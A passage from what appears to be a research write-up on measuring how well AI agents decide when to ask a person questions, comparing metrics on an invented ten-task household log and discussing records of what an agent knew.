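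Whether the agent should search before asking depends on $\kappa$, the penalty for interrupting the person. In this example, the agent should ask immediately if $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if $\kappa$ is 3, and after three failed searches if $\kappa$ is 8.

Having other work to do can make it better to ask early. An agent that has to heat a mug and put it away, but doesn't know where it goes, can ask and then heat the mug while it waits for the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with such work should ask at once, while an otherwise identical agent without it should search first. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer is 50% without the extra work and 75% with it, though both agents behave optimally. They conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

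The penalty for asking also depends on who else is waiting. If two agents need answers from the same person and can do nothing in the meantime, answering one delays the other by $1/a$ periods on average. With $a = 0.5$ and delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the person should answer the more urgent question first, which adds an average penalty of 2 to the other task. A redundant question that reaches the person first causes the same kind of delay and gives the agent that asked it no new information.

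Wang and colleagues tested this on sets of four purchasing agents, all run by OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and sharing one simulated person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, a policy that accounted for these delays asked 3.0 questions per set, compared with 4.0 for a policy that ignored them. The first policy cost 11.2% less on average, but there were only ten sets and the saving varied widely among them.

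In their model, every answer is correct and agents never act on a guess. A measure for households would also need to count the work of correcting wrong guesses.

### Measuring the same ten tasks

An invented log shows how the measures differ. The agent carries out ten tasks in one home, and nobody else moves anything. A question is necessary if the task depends on something that only the person knows and has not yet told the agent.

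| Task | What happens | Question necessary? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bring my mug to the desk | Asks which of two mugs; the person says the blue one | Yes | None |
| 2. Put a pen in drawer 2 | Sees scissors in the drawer | No | None |
| 3. Put the vase away | Asks where it belongs | Yes | None |
| 4. Put the scissors on the table | Asks where the scissors are | No | Redundant question |
| 5. Move the lamp | Asks where to put it | Yes | None |
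| 6. Put a clean plate in the cabinet | Takes a plate without checking it; the plate is clean | No | Ungrounded action, lucky |
| 7. Wash my mug | Asks which mug is the person's | No | Redundant question |
| 8. Put soap by the sink | Finds soap and delivers it | No | None |
| 9. Bring my book | Picks one of two books without asking; it is the wrong one | Yes | Missed question |
| 10. Switch on the lamp | Goes straight to where it put the lamp | No | None |

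Task 9 also contains an ungrounded action, since the agent acts on a guess about which book the person wants.

The agent completes nine of the ten tasks and asks five questions. If each task takes six steps, plus one for each question, the total is 65 steps, or 13.8 completed tasks per 100 steps. Three of the five questions are necessary, so precision is 0.60. The agent asks three of the four necessary questions, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. It requests five facts and needs four, for a net excess of one.

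| Measure | Result | Two redundant questions | Lucky ungrounded action | Missed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | Not detected | Counts as a success | One failed task |
| Tasks per 100 steps | 13.8 | Lower the score from 14.3 | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| F1 | 0.67 | Lower precision | Not detected | Lowers recall |
| Net excess facts | +1 | Add 2 | Not detected | Subtracts 1 |
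| Grounded success rate | 80% | Not detected | Doesn't count as a success | One failed task |

The number of tasks per step, a measure similar to the score in Multiround ALFWorld, rewards the lucky guess. Taking one step to check the plate would have lowered the agent's score from 13.8 to 13.6.

F1 reflects the redundant questions here because each occurs in a task that needed no question. If the agent had asked twice about the mug during task 1, F1 would not have changed, but the number of excess facts would have risen by one.

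SMH-Bench's judge would probably reject the questions in tasks 4 and 7 if its inputs included the earlier tasks. It couldn't detect the other two errors, because it judges only questions that the agent asks. This log isn't enough to compute a paired score, which requires a second version of each task with one detail changed.

These figures don't show which error mattered most. Suppose each question takes the person one minute, half for the interruption and half for the answer, and replacing the wrong book takes five minutes. The two redundant questions waste two minutes. Asking about the book would have taken one minute and saved five, so not asking wastes a net four minutes. The plate caused no trouble this time. But if one plate in ten is dirty, and dealing with a dirty one takes five minutes, skipping the check wastes half a minute on average. A measure that counts only what went wrong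 would record that loss as zero.

### A record of what the agent knew

A direct measure needs to record each fact that the agent observes or hears, with the source and the time. It also needs the time at which the fact stops being true and a list of the facts that each action relies on. Let $\ell$ be the time when the agent learned a fact and $x$ the time when the fact stopped being true. A question about it at time $t$ is redundant if

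$$\ell < t < x.$$

The same record separates several errors that can look alike in a list of commands.

| Status of the fact | If the agent asks | If the agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and still true | Redundant question | Grounded action |
| Learned but no longer true | Useful check | Outdated belief |
| Reported by the answerer but never true | Useful check | Error caused by the answerer |
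| Never learned | Informative question | Ungrounded action |

In ALFWorld, a program can record what the agent has seen and when it changes, but questions and answers in free text are harder to record. Wan and colleagues have their simulated user return an identifier for each fact it reveals, and a separate process records which facts the agent requested. Even so, 78 of their 2,088 attempts lacked a complete record of requests.

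The hardest part is working out which facts an action relied on. For an ambiguous command such as "go to drawer 3", a researcher could remove the observation about that drawer from the history and rerun the model several times from that point. If the model still goes straight to the drawer as often as before, it probably wasn't relying on that observation.

The number of redundant questions also needs to be divided by the number of tasks that depended on something the agent had learned in an earlier task. The invented log has three such tasks, which depended on where the scissors were, which mug was the person's, and where the lamp was. The agent asked needlessly in two of them. Reporting two redundant questions in ten tasks would make its memory look much better than it was. An agent whose tasks never depended on an earlier fact could ask no redundant questions without remembering anything.
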